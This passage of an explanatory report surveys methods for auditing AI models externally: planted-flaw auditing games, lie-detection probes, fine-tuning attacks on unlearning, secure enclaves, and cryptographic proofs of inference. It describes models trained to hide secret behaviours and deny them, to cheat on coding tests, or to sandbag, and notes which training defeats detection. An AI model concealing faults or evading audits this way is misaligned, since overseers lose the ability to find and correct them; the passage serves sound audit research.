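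Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison with an AI investigator in place of human teams. They planted 14 behaviours, including constant flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to admit to them. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model with one tool at a time and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

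The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. It had a second AI model write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. No white-box tool did as well overall. One that pushed the model's activations towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often reported faults they did not have.

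Access to internals did help uncover particular secrets. One group of models was secretly hostile to AI regulation. The investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable topics, but in 15 of 16 with a black-box tool that wrote the start of the model's reply.

These results suggest that more access does not always mean a better audit. Access to a model's internals may still be useful, because the investigator often used it badly. In a model that cheated on coding tests, the white-box tool picked out features about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have followed up on those features.

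The successful black-box tools also needed more than an ordinary account, because a chat window does not let a user write the beginning of the model's reply or remove the chat format. A developer could block both functions under a contract that specifies only "black-box access", so the contract should name them.

Detection depended heavily on how a model had learned its secret. Training on documents that described the behaviour left traces that were fairly easy to find. When the models learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across tools fell to 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models a real frontier model with a hidden fault would resemble.

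Other researchers have had similar difficulties. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues asked investigators to find models that hid their abilities. Neither queries nor probes worked reliably, but being allowed to fine-tune the models helped somewhat. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box methods missed a planted loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom the model favored.

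Knowing what to look for may matter as much as access. Liu and Yang also planted a single flaw in each of 24 stroke models, such as predicting too little risk for one group of patients. Their AI auditor found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs using only queries. But its instructions named the three kinds of flaw to report, and a simple script written for those three kinds found all 24. The auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60% failed their test, mostly because the effect was real but small. A regulator who received such a list would still have to identify the serious flaw.

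### Fine-tuning as a test

Deep access also lets an evaluator change a model and test what it can do afterwards. Che and colleagues tested unlearning this way. Unlearning is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to produce 64 models that knew less about biology useful for making weapons, and added one model released by other researchers. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five kinds of attack through the models' inputs and six that altered their activations or weights.

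The most successful unlearning method reduced the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best input attack raised accuracy to just 28%, so an evaluator who could only query the model would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%. None of the fine-tuning attacks took more than 16 training steps or 128 examples.

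On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private attack that most of the researchers could not see in advance, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

The best prompt found so far gives only a minimum for what users could extract. Fine-tuning usually gives a higher figure that new prompts are unlikely to exceed. That figure is a more cautious basis for a decision than a list of failed prompts, though the five exceptions in the British test show that it is not a guaranteed maximum.

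The meaning of the higher figure depends on who can alter the model. If anyone can download the weights, attackers can do the same fine-tuning, and 66% is the realistic score. If the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers cannot fine-tune them, the figure may describe an ability no user can reach. A developer could fairly object to a report that presented that figure as the risk from the public product, though it would still be relevant if someone stole the weights.

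This kind of test does not require a developer to hand over its weights. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 already let customers train a model they could not copy. The experiments so far are narrow, since Che and colleagues used only versions of one small model. *TamperBench* (2026) has since brought many tampering attacks and safety tests into a common toolkit, which should make it easier to repeat the experiments on other models.

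### Trading access for data and computing power

If a developer refuses to open its model, an auditor might be able to compensate by sending more queries or using more computing power. Goyal and colleagues tested when this works by varying how many of the model's internal layers the auditor could see (access), the number of queries (data), and the size of the auditor's probe (compute).

For each combination, they trained a probe on cases with known answers and tested it on new cases, repeating this 64 times with different random choices. They drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well. If a curve connects a combination with much access and little data to one with little access and much data, an auditor and a developer could trade one for the other. They applied the method to three tasks.

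| Task | What the auditor has to decide | Models under audit | Data | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | How far apart the average predictions for two groups are | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Substituted answers | Whether the developer returned the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
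| Lies | Whether a language model's reply is a lie | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

**Fairness.** The quantity to estimate was a simple difference:

fairness gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap in approval rates is 0.15. Access to more internal layers reduced the average error in estimates of this gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters.

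This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. In the example above, an auditor who compared the approval rates of 50 people from each group would typically be wrong by about 0.10 because of chance differences in sampling. With 5,000 people from each group, the error would be about 0.01. A developer that wants to protect its model's internals could reasonably offer a fairness auditor more queries instead of access to them.

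**Substituted answers.** For the other two tasks, Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If a detector gives every reply a suspicion score, its AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50, and always ranking the dishonest reply higher gives 1.

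In this task a dishonest developer receives one input but returns the model's answer to another, perhaps to hide a discriminatory decision. The researchers chose the other input so that it gave the opposite decision with similar confidence. When the auditor saw only the decisions, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe, because a decision alone doesn't show which input produced it.

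Averaged over all the data and probe sizes, access to the numerical score behind each decision raised AUROC by 0.08, and access to the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer, which is closest to the input, added 0.05, probably because it still contained details of the input that later layers had discarded. These gains brought the average to only about 0.69, so even an auditor who could see every layer would often have been fooled.

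More data stopped helping after about 100 queries per model. An auditor worried about substitution would therefore gain little by accepting a larger query allowance instead of internal access. Goyal and colleagues argue that a developer would find it harder to fake several layers of activations than a single answer, but they did not test a developer who tried to fake the activations too.

**Lies.** The transcripts for the third task came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies by models whose weights anyone can download. Each model had instructions either to tell the truth or to deceive, and then said whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The auditor's probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions.

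| What the probe had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

A single hidden layer thus helped slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in data. The layer nearest the output provided nearly all the benefit, adding 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when the auditor had 3,000 transcripts.

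For each layer, the probe received only the average of the activations over the reply, compressed to 256 numbers. A developer might agree to release that much and still refuse to let an auditor explore the whole model. However, the amount of access an auditor needs varies between models. With reply text alone, AUROC was 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where it also kept rising as the auditor saw deeper layers. A rule that required access to one layer might be enough for one company's model and too weak for another's.

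A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can also raise many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, which is roughly consistent with that score. Among 1,000 replies that include ten lies, it would catch nine and wrongly flag about 50 honest ones. An auditor could use the detector to choose which replies to examine, but not to conclude that a flagged reply was a lie.

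The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. These included denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, choosing a different answer when harm was at stake, and claiming the opposite of an established self-description. With all the layers and the most data, average AUROC was 0.99 on the familiar lies and 0.67 on the new ones. When the lie was choosing a different answer, AUROC fell to 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing.

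More access and more data sometimes made this worse. When the probes had access to hidden layers, extra transcripts lowered their average score on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which may be absent from other lies. An audit that relies on a detector with an excellent score on known lies could therefore wrongly clear a model that lies in another way.

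The classifiers in both sets were tiny, with five input features each, so their results are better evidence of what kind of information an audit needs than of how much it needs. The language models were far larger, but they were open-weight models tested on a single task, and most of the high scores concern lies the models were instructed to tell. The scores also depend on the design of the probes. A better method might achieve more with the same access, so a failure at one level does not prove that the access is insufficient.

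Conditions were also unusually favorable in all these experiments, because the researchers held the models themselves and knew which answers were right. An auditor of a closed model would have to trust the developer's interface to supply activations from the right model. A developer could reduce the need for this trust by running both the model and the auditor's tests in a secure enclave, where the hardware can sign a statement of what code it ran.

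## Secure enclaves: checks that rest on trusted hardware

Structured access lets a developer keep its weights, but the evaluator has to send its tests to the developer's servers. A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or change its contents. If the tests are run on the model inside an enclave, neither side has to give its files to the other.

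### Why evaluators have secrets too

An evaluator's questions can end up in a developer's training data, even by accident, and inflate later scores. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, such as those a government might write to test a model's knowledge of cyberattacks.

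*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that evaluators, too, may need to hide their methods. It gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars detected official emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed and other signs, and reduced their emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

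Bucknall and colleagues define a mutual privacy problem as one in which each side needs to know something that the other wants to hide. An evaluator may need to study a model's internals, which the developer guards. The developer wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the easiest way to find out is to watch the tests, which the evaluator may want to keep private. A developer's promise not to record the tests is weak protection because the evaluator cannot verify it. The organisers of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

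Hiding tests from the developer makes it harder for the developer to help evaluators. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of that help by giving evaluators more access and information. Evaluators might waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but they would stay more independent.

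The two sides could instead ask a neutral third party to run the test, but both would have to trust it with everything. An enclave replaces the third party, so both sides have to trust the people who made the machine and, to some extent, those who run it.

### How an enclave evaluation works

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so an operator who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

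The chip also calculates a short fingerprint of the software in the enclave. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint. The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the fingerprint. The fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. Ideally the code is public, so that anyone can build the same program and compare fingerprints.

An evaluation then goes roughly as follows:

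1. The developer supplies the program that runs the model, and the evaluator supplies the program that runs and scores the tests. They agree on the code and on what result will come out. Each side has to trust its own reviewers to notice any instruction that would send its secrets elsewhere.
2. One side, or a cloud company, starts the enclave, and both sides load their files in encrypted form. So far they need to trust only the encryption, because the machine does not have the keys.
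3. Each side requests an attestation and checks the signature and the fingerprint. It also sends a random number that must appear in the reply, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. Both sides have to trust the manufacturer to have kept its signing keys safe, and they need the fingerprint to cover all the software that could leak their data.
4. Each side sends the enclave the key to its own files, through a channel that only this enclave can decrypt. From here on, both depend on the hardware to keep the operator out.
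5. The enclave runs the tests. The evaluator has to trust the developer to have loaded the right weights, unless it already has a fingerprint of them.
6. The enclave sends the agreed result to the agreed recipients and shuts down. Both sides have to trust their own judgement that the result gives away little else.

The first step is difficult when the code itself is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its program. Software would then check that the hidden parts use only approved basic functions, such as adding two lists of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave. The evaluator would not learn how the model works, but would know that the hidden code could not pass on the evaluator's questions.

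### From GPT-2 to Gemini

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 GPU (the kind of chip that runs large AI models) in Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model from 2019, as a stand-in for its own models, and the institute used five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

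The 2024 pilot showed that two organisations could follow the procedure, but neither had anything at stake. The evaluator could also see the model's architecture (its internal layout), which a company would normally want to hide. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot missed the central milestone of protecting real secrets.

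In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion parameters, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The enclave could not use a GPU, so they ran the model on CPU cores and compressed its weights to fit in the enclave's memory. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic content.

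| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four cores, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four cores, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, full-precision model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, and most of the delay came from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. By their prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They expect an enclave that includes a GPU to be far cheaper.

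The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, used prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had ever processed. These prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review had become a bigger obstacle than computing. They published no safety scores, so the pilot's contribution was the test procedure.

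Google's role in the test weakened the protection of the evaluators' prompts, because Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and operated the services that signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave's guarantees hold unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, but here the cloud provider was the company that was not meant to see the prompts. Google also found it too difficult to run the model using only open-source components, so AVERI could not inspect all the code. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The test would have been more convincing on another company's cloud.

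Flash Lite is a small, inexpensive model that fits on one GPU, but an enclave can hold much larger models. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how the Brussels think tank Pour Demain tested GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs. Ordinary use of the model was 6.7% slower with the protection on. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the test is better evidence of speed than of a developer's willingness to take part. Trask and colleagues still list evaluation across many connected machines as future work.

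Developers also build enclaves for their own purposes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how to run a model so that the cloud company can read neither the users' data nor the weights. It suggests that the owner of a model with dangerous abilities might want to make the weights inaccessible even to itself from the start of training. Google runs Private AI Compute on its own chips, which check one another's attestations before they exchange data, and Google Cloud (2026) announced a similar platform built with Apple. Although these services protect users from the operator rather than an evaluator's tests from a developer, a company that already runs models this way has done much of the engineering an enclave evaluation needs.

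### Attacks on the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, someone with physical access to a server can place a device between the processor and its memory and extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. Some of these keys sign attestations, and an attacker can use them to bypass Nvidia's protection too. With a forged attestation, an attacker could trick an evaluator into sending its tests to an unprotected machine. The security site Unmitigated Risk puts the cost of the device at about $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) notes that researchers had published two similar attacks on older memory weeks earlier.

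An attacker may not need to open the machine. Side-channel attacks use indirect clues, such as how long a calculation takes or how the encrypted memory changes. Unmitigated Risk lists one from 2024 that extracted a model's weights. It also lists a flaw that Google found in AMD chips in 2025, which allowed malicious code to run at a very low level. The OpenMined pilot's organisers warn that larger clusters could leak more, because the timing of messages between GPUs may reveal something about the model.

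Guards and locks, the usual defence against physical attacks, keep most thieves out of a data centre, but they don't stop a developer that hosts an evaluation in its own facility. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that TEE.fail also requires control of the machine's operating system. The host would normally have that too. A dishonest developer could then read the tests or invent a good result. If the evaluator hosted the machine, the weights would be at risk instead.

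The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, similarly finds that, for cloud computing in general, the technology is not secure enough against a targeted attack by a hostile administrator. It also notes that manufacturers explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. It still recommends enclaves as an extra layer of defence, preferably on a trusted provider's machines or on hardware the user controls. For an AI evaluation, this suggests keeping the hardware with a neutral host, in a locked room that neither side can enter alone, much like using a neutral office for a source code inspection. A developer would have little reason to attack the hardware to see a routine benchmark, but it might be tempted if the test decided whether it could release a model.

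Mistakes in the surrounding software can defeat an enclave without any attack on the chip. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe, in a system Meta built to keep users' AI requests private. In one, the system loaded some settings after taking the software's fingerprint, so a malicious employee could have used them to run harmful code while the attestation still looked correct. Trail of Bits also describes how the problems were fixed, which supports having an outside review before anyone relies on an enclave.

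Such a review is expensive and can still have gaps. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 working days on Google's Private AI Compute with ten consultants, and its assignment excluded the part based on AMD's enclaves. ANSSI found that customers of the cloud services then available could not verify all the software that starts up in a protected virtual machine. Trask and colleagues had a similar problem in 2026, because outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but could not rebuild an identical copy to compare fingerprints.

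Both sides also depend on the chip manufacturer, whose lowest-level code is secret. Trask and colleagues reply that this code is the same for every customer, so a cloud operator cannot use it to target one evaluator. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' chips. This makes the result more credible but increases the risk of a leak. If each of three chips has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker could forge all three results is about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one chip leaks the weights and the tests is about 14%. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid relying on a chip manufacturer but is currently far slower.

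### Leaks through the permitted result

Even a perfect enclave has to release test results, and a dishonest evaluator could write a test program that hides pieces of the model in them. The size of the output limits how much can leak. Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 32 billion bits when compressed to 4 bits per weight. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries fewer than seven bits, so the evaluator would need nearly five billion scores to copy the model. The activations from one layer for a single token, however, contain about 65,000 bits. A developer could safely release many scores but would have to limit internal data much more strictly.

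The developer can learn about the tests in the same way. It learns much more from a score for each question than from an average, and a full transcript reveals the questions. In the Gemini test, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers, and Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers. This was more useful to AVERI than a single score, but it gave AVERI the full text of Gemini's answers, as an ordinary customer would get. An enclave therefore does not remove the need to limit queries to prevent distillation.

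Another option is to check the output before it leaves the enclave. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a prototype that puts a second AI model in the enclave to monitor and reword the first model's output. Rewording can destroy a message hidden in the choice of words, but it could also remove evidence, since an evaluator may need the model's exact answer to judge whether its instructions for a weapon would work.

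### Room for unplanned tests

An evaluator who needs advance approval for every program cannot easily follow up a surprising result, and the experiments with planted flaws suggest that finding a flaw often depends on asking the right next question. In the 2024 pilot, preparation and approval took almost 27 minutes for a tiny public dataset, and a developer's lawyers would probably need much longer for a real model.

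The two sides could approve a set of tools instead of a fixed list of questions. The evaluator could then choose new inputs during the test and would need fresh approval only for a new kind of tool. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue for secure tests that look inside a model. In the GLM-5.1 test, Pour Demain used a tool that records the model's activations. The wider design would also let evaluators change activations and calculate gradients, and it restricts and monitors whatever leaves the enclave.

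Looking inside the model this way made it run more slowly. With the recording tool attached, the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 33.4%, compared with 6.7% in ordinary use. The main processor normally starts each step of the model's work with one instruction to the GPU, but the tool has to interrupt at every layer, and the enclave encrypts all the extra traffic between the two chips. The tool itself caused a larger delay than the enclave did. In one set of timings without the enclave, the tool lengthened a run from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds, and adding the enclave raised that to 2.168 seconds. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could avoid much of the added delay, but even the current delay would be tolerable for an audit.

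### Whether customers get the tested model

McCann-Sayles and Verma write that an enclave lets auditors know they are testing the correct weights. This is true only if the auditors already have a trustworthy fingerprint of those weights. Otherwise, a developer could load a safer model into the enclave than the one it sells, and the attestation would be accurate but apply to the wrong weights.

Schnabl and colleagues address this by running the public service in an enclave too. After the audit, the first enclave publishes a signed record that links the model's fingerprint to its score. The enclave that serves customers checks its own model against this record and does not start if the fingerprints differ. With each answer, it sends a signed statement that the customer can check. If the developer changes the weights, the fingerprint changes and the old audit no longer applies. The filters and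 standing instructions would need their own fingerprints.

The prototype weakens this link by letting a developer audit a compressed model and deploy the original. Compression can lower a model's ability, as the accuracy figures suggest, so the compressed copy might pass a test for dangerous knowledge that the full model would fail. Enclaves with GPUs would remove much of the need for compression.

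A developer could also test many versions privately and announce only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a study which found that one company had tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, before publishing its top scorer. An enclave would confirm that the winning score was genuine, but the other 26 would stay hidden unless the evaluator required a public record of every run.

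## Cryptographic proofs and recomputation: checks without trusted hardware

An enclave evaluation depends on the chip manufacturer, whose hardware signs the attestation. A developer can instead use a cryptographic proof, which needs no special hardware, to show that a particular set of secret weights produced a particular answer. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer, but making it takes many times more computing than producing the answer. It takes less computing to have someone the developer trusts with the weights rerun a random sample of answers.

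A check with a proof has four steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, a short fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them.
2. It runs the model on a customer's prompt and returns the answer.
3. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed weights give that answer to that prompt but reveals nothing else about the weights.
4. The customer, or anyone else who has the commitment, prompt, answer and proof, runs a program that accepts or rejects the proof.

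### A proof for a one-line model

Suppose the whole model is one line:

answer = w × input + b

The developer keeps w = 3 and b = 1 secret. A customer sends the input 2 and gets the answer 7. The developer wants to prove that 7 is correct without revealing the 3 or the 1.

One way is to use a type of commitment that the cryptographer Torben Pedersen published in 1991. For each secret number s, the developer picks a random number r, calculates 2^s × 3^r, and publishes only the remainder after dividing the result by 23.

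- For w = 3 and the random number 5, 2^3 × 3^5 = 1,944, which leaves a remainder of 12.
- For b = 1 and the random number 6, 2^1 × 3^6 = 1,458, which leaves a remainder of 9.

The published commitments are therefore 12 and 9. Squaring the first doubles the secret and the random number inside it, and multiplying by the second adds its secret and random number. The result, 12² × 9 = 1,296, leaves a remainder of 8, so 8 must be a commitment to 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 with the random number 2 × 5 + 6 = 16. The developer reveals this random number. The customer calculates 2^7 × 3^16, finds that it also leaves a remainder of 8, and accepts 7 as the answer. If the developer had claimed 8 instead, the customer would have got a remainder of 16 and rejected the claim.

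The published 12 does not reveal the weight, because any whole number from 0 to 10 could have produced it with a suitable random number. For that reason, a dishonest developer could later claim a different weight when the numbers are this small. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can find another weight and random number that produce the same published value.

The proof hides the weights, but the answers still reveal something about them. If the customer also learns that the input 5 gives the answer 16, the weight must be (16 − 7) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3. For the same reason, a zero-knowledge proof does nothing to prevent distillation.

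### From one line to a language model

A language model has billions of weights and many layers, and some of its steps, such as rounding, are not simple additions or multiplications. The developer therefore commits to the intermediate results as well as the weights, and the proof shows that each result follows from earlier ones. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that commits to about 600 billion numbers to prove one run of a 32-billion-parameter model on 16,384 tokens.

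The proof system turns all these numbers into polynomials and compares the polynomials at random points, so the checker does not have to go through the numbers themselves. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the checker picks one point at random from about 2^124 possibilities, as in Solberg's system, it has almost no chance of missing a difference. For steps such as rounding, the proof shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. The random points come from a fingerprint of what the developer has already committed to, so the developer cannot choose convenient ones.

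A proof also needs exact arithmetic, but AI models normally use floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds after each step. The order of the steps can therefore change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The order varies with the hardware and the number of requests the server is handling at once.

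Proof systems usually avoid this problem by replacing the model with a slightly different version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. The loss on practical tasks can be much smaller. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

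A developer therefore has to either serve the whole-number version to its customers or offer proofs about a slightly different model from the one it serves. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that under the second option, an honest developer will sometimes be unable to produce a proof because the two versions give different answers. These failures can also leak information, since they depend on the model's hidden calculations.

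### The falling cost of proofs

The first proofs for modern AI models were slow or covered only small models. ZkAudit, which Suppakit Waiwitlikhit, Daniel Kang and colleagues presented in 2024, handled image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. The same year, zkLLM proved a run of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. This took roughly 15 minutes for an input of 2,048 tokens, according to *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024). In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described zero-knowledge checking as thousands of times slower than running the model, citing zkLLM.

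That figure was soon out of date. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prover that the company's Frontier Red Team built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. FlashProve processes only the parameters in use and loads them one layer at a time, so it needs only one GPU.

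| System | Model | Tokens proved together | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | About 15 minutes | Short | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 24 requests of 1,024 | Under 4 minutes | 18.78 MB per request | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | About 141 MB | No |

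FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 GPU, compared with about two for zkLLM. The hardware and models differ, so this is only a rough measure of progress. Anyone can check a FlashProve proof in about 20 seconds without a GPU. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model with vLLM, a standard program for serving models. At the heaviest load tested, it took about 94 times as much. An enclave with GPUs slows a model far less.

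The speed also depends on proving many requests together. With a single request, FlashProve proves only 17.41 tokens per second, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. At that rate, proving a full 1,024-token request takes about a minute, so a customer would normally receive the answer before the proof.

FlashProve does not yet verify a whole conversation. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, while people often give current models much longer documents. Solberg, who built the competing Sable system, points out that a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but to a looser standard. FlashProve also does not check sampling, the weighted random draw models usually use to choose each token, and it would accept a reply that the developer had cut short.

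Sable covers the complete reply, including the random draws and the point where the model stops. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, and each proof reveals a little about the model's internal numbers. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights entirely, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve avoids this with a commitment that hides the weights, but each commitment covers at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests in batches of 24. The developer then has to make a new one, which takes about 39 minutes.

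FlashProve's security depends on the strength of standard hash functions (which produce the fingerprints) and on correct software. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol rejects false statements and hides the weights. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly. The prover, which makes the proofs, has had only ordinary testing. A fault in it could leak the developer's weights, but a correct checker would still reject a false proof.

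Other companies report similar speeds with less evidence. The developers of Attestable claim 53 tokens per second on one H100 for Gemma 4 31B, but as of August 2026 they had released nothing that would let outsiders repeat the test, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years. But proving an answer costs 72 times as much as running the model, so no developer is likely to prove every answer.

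### Rerunning a sample of answers

Someone who holds the weights can check an answer by running the model again. This could be a government institute, or an auditor working on the developer's premises. If a developer secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model, the auditor can expose this by checking a random sample:

chance of catching at least one substituted answer = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Here f is the fraction of answers that came from the wrong model and n is the number of answers the auditor checks. If f is 1% and n is 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. 300 checks are enough whether the developer gives a million answers a day or a billion. If f is 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

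The calculation assumes that the developer cannot tell which answers the auditor will choose. The developer should therefore commit to a log of all its requests and answers before the auditor draws the sample. The developer could leave the substituted answers out of the log, so some customers also need to check that their own conversations are in it.

It also assumes that every check is reliable. If the check detects only half of the substituted answers, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding one. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, a sample of 300 will produce about three false alarms even if the developer is honest, so the auditor cannot treat a single mismatch as proof of cheating.

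Reruns can easily produce such mismatches even when nobody has cheated. Floating-point rounding may change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and one different token can change everything after it. The auditor also needs the random seed, the number that determined the model's random draws, or the rerun will probably produce different words.

The auditor can compare the model's activations, not just its text, and allow for small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fingerprint that stays similar when the activations are similar, whereas an ordinary fingerprint changes completely if one number changes slightly. In the paper's tests, this method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms, across several types of GPU.

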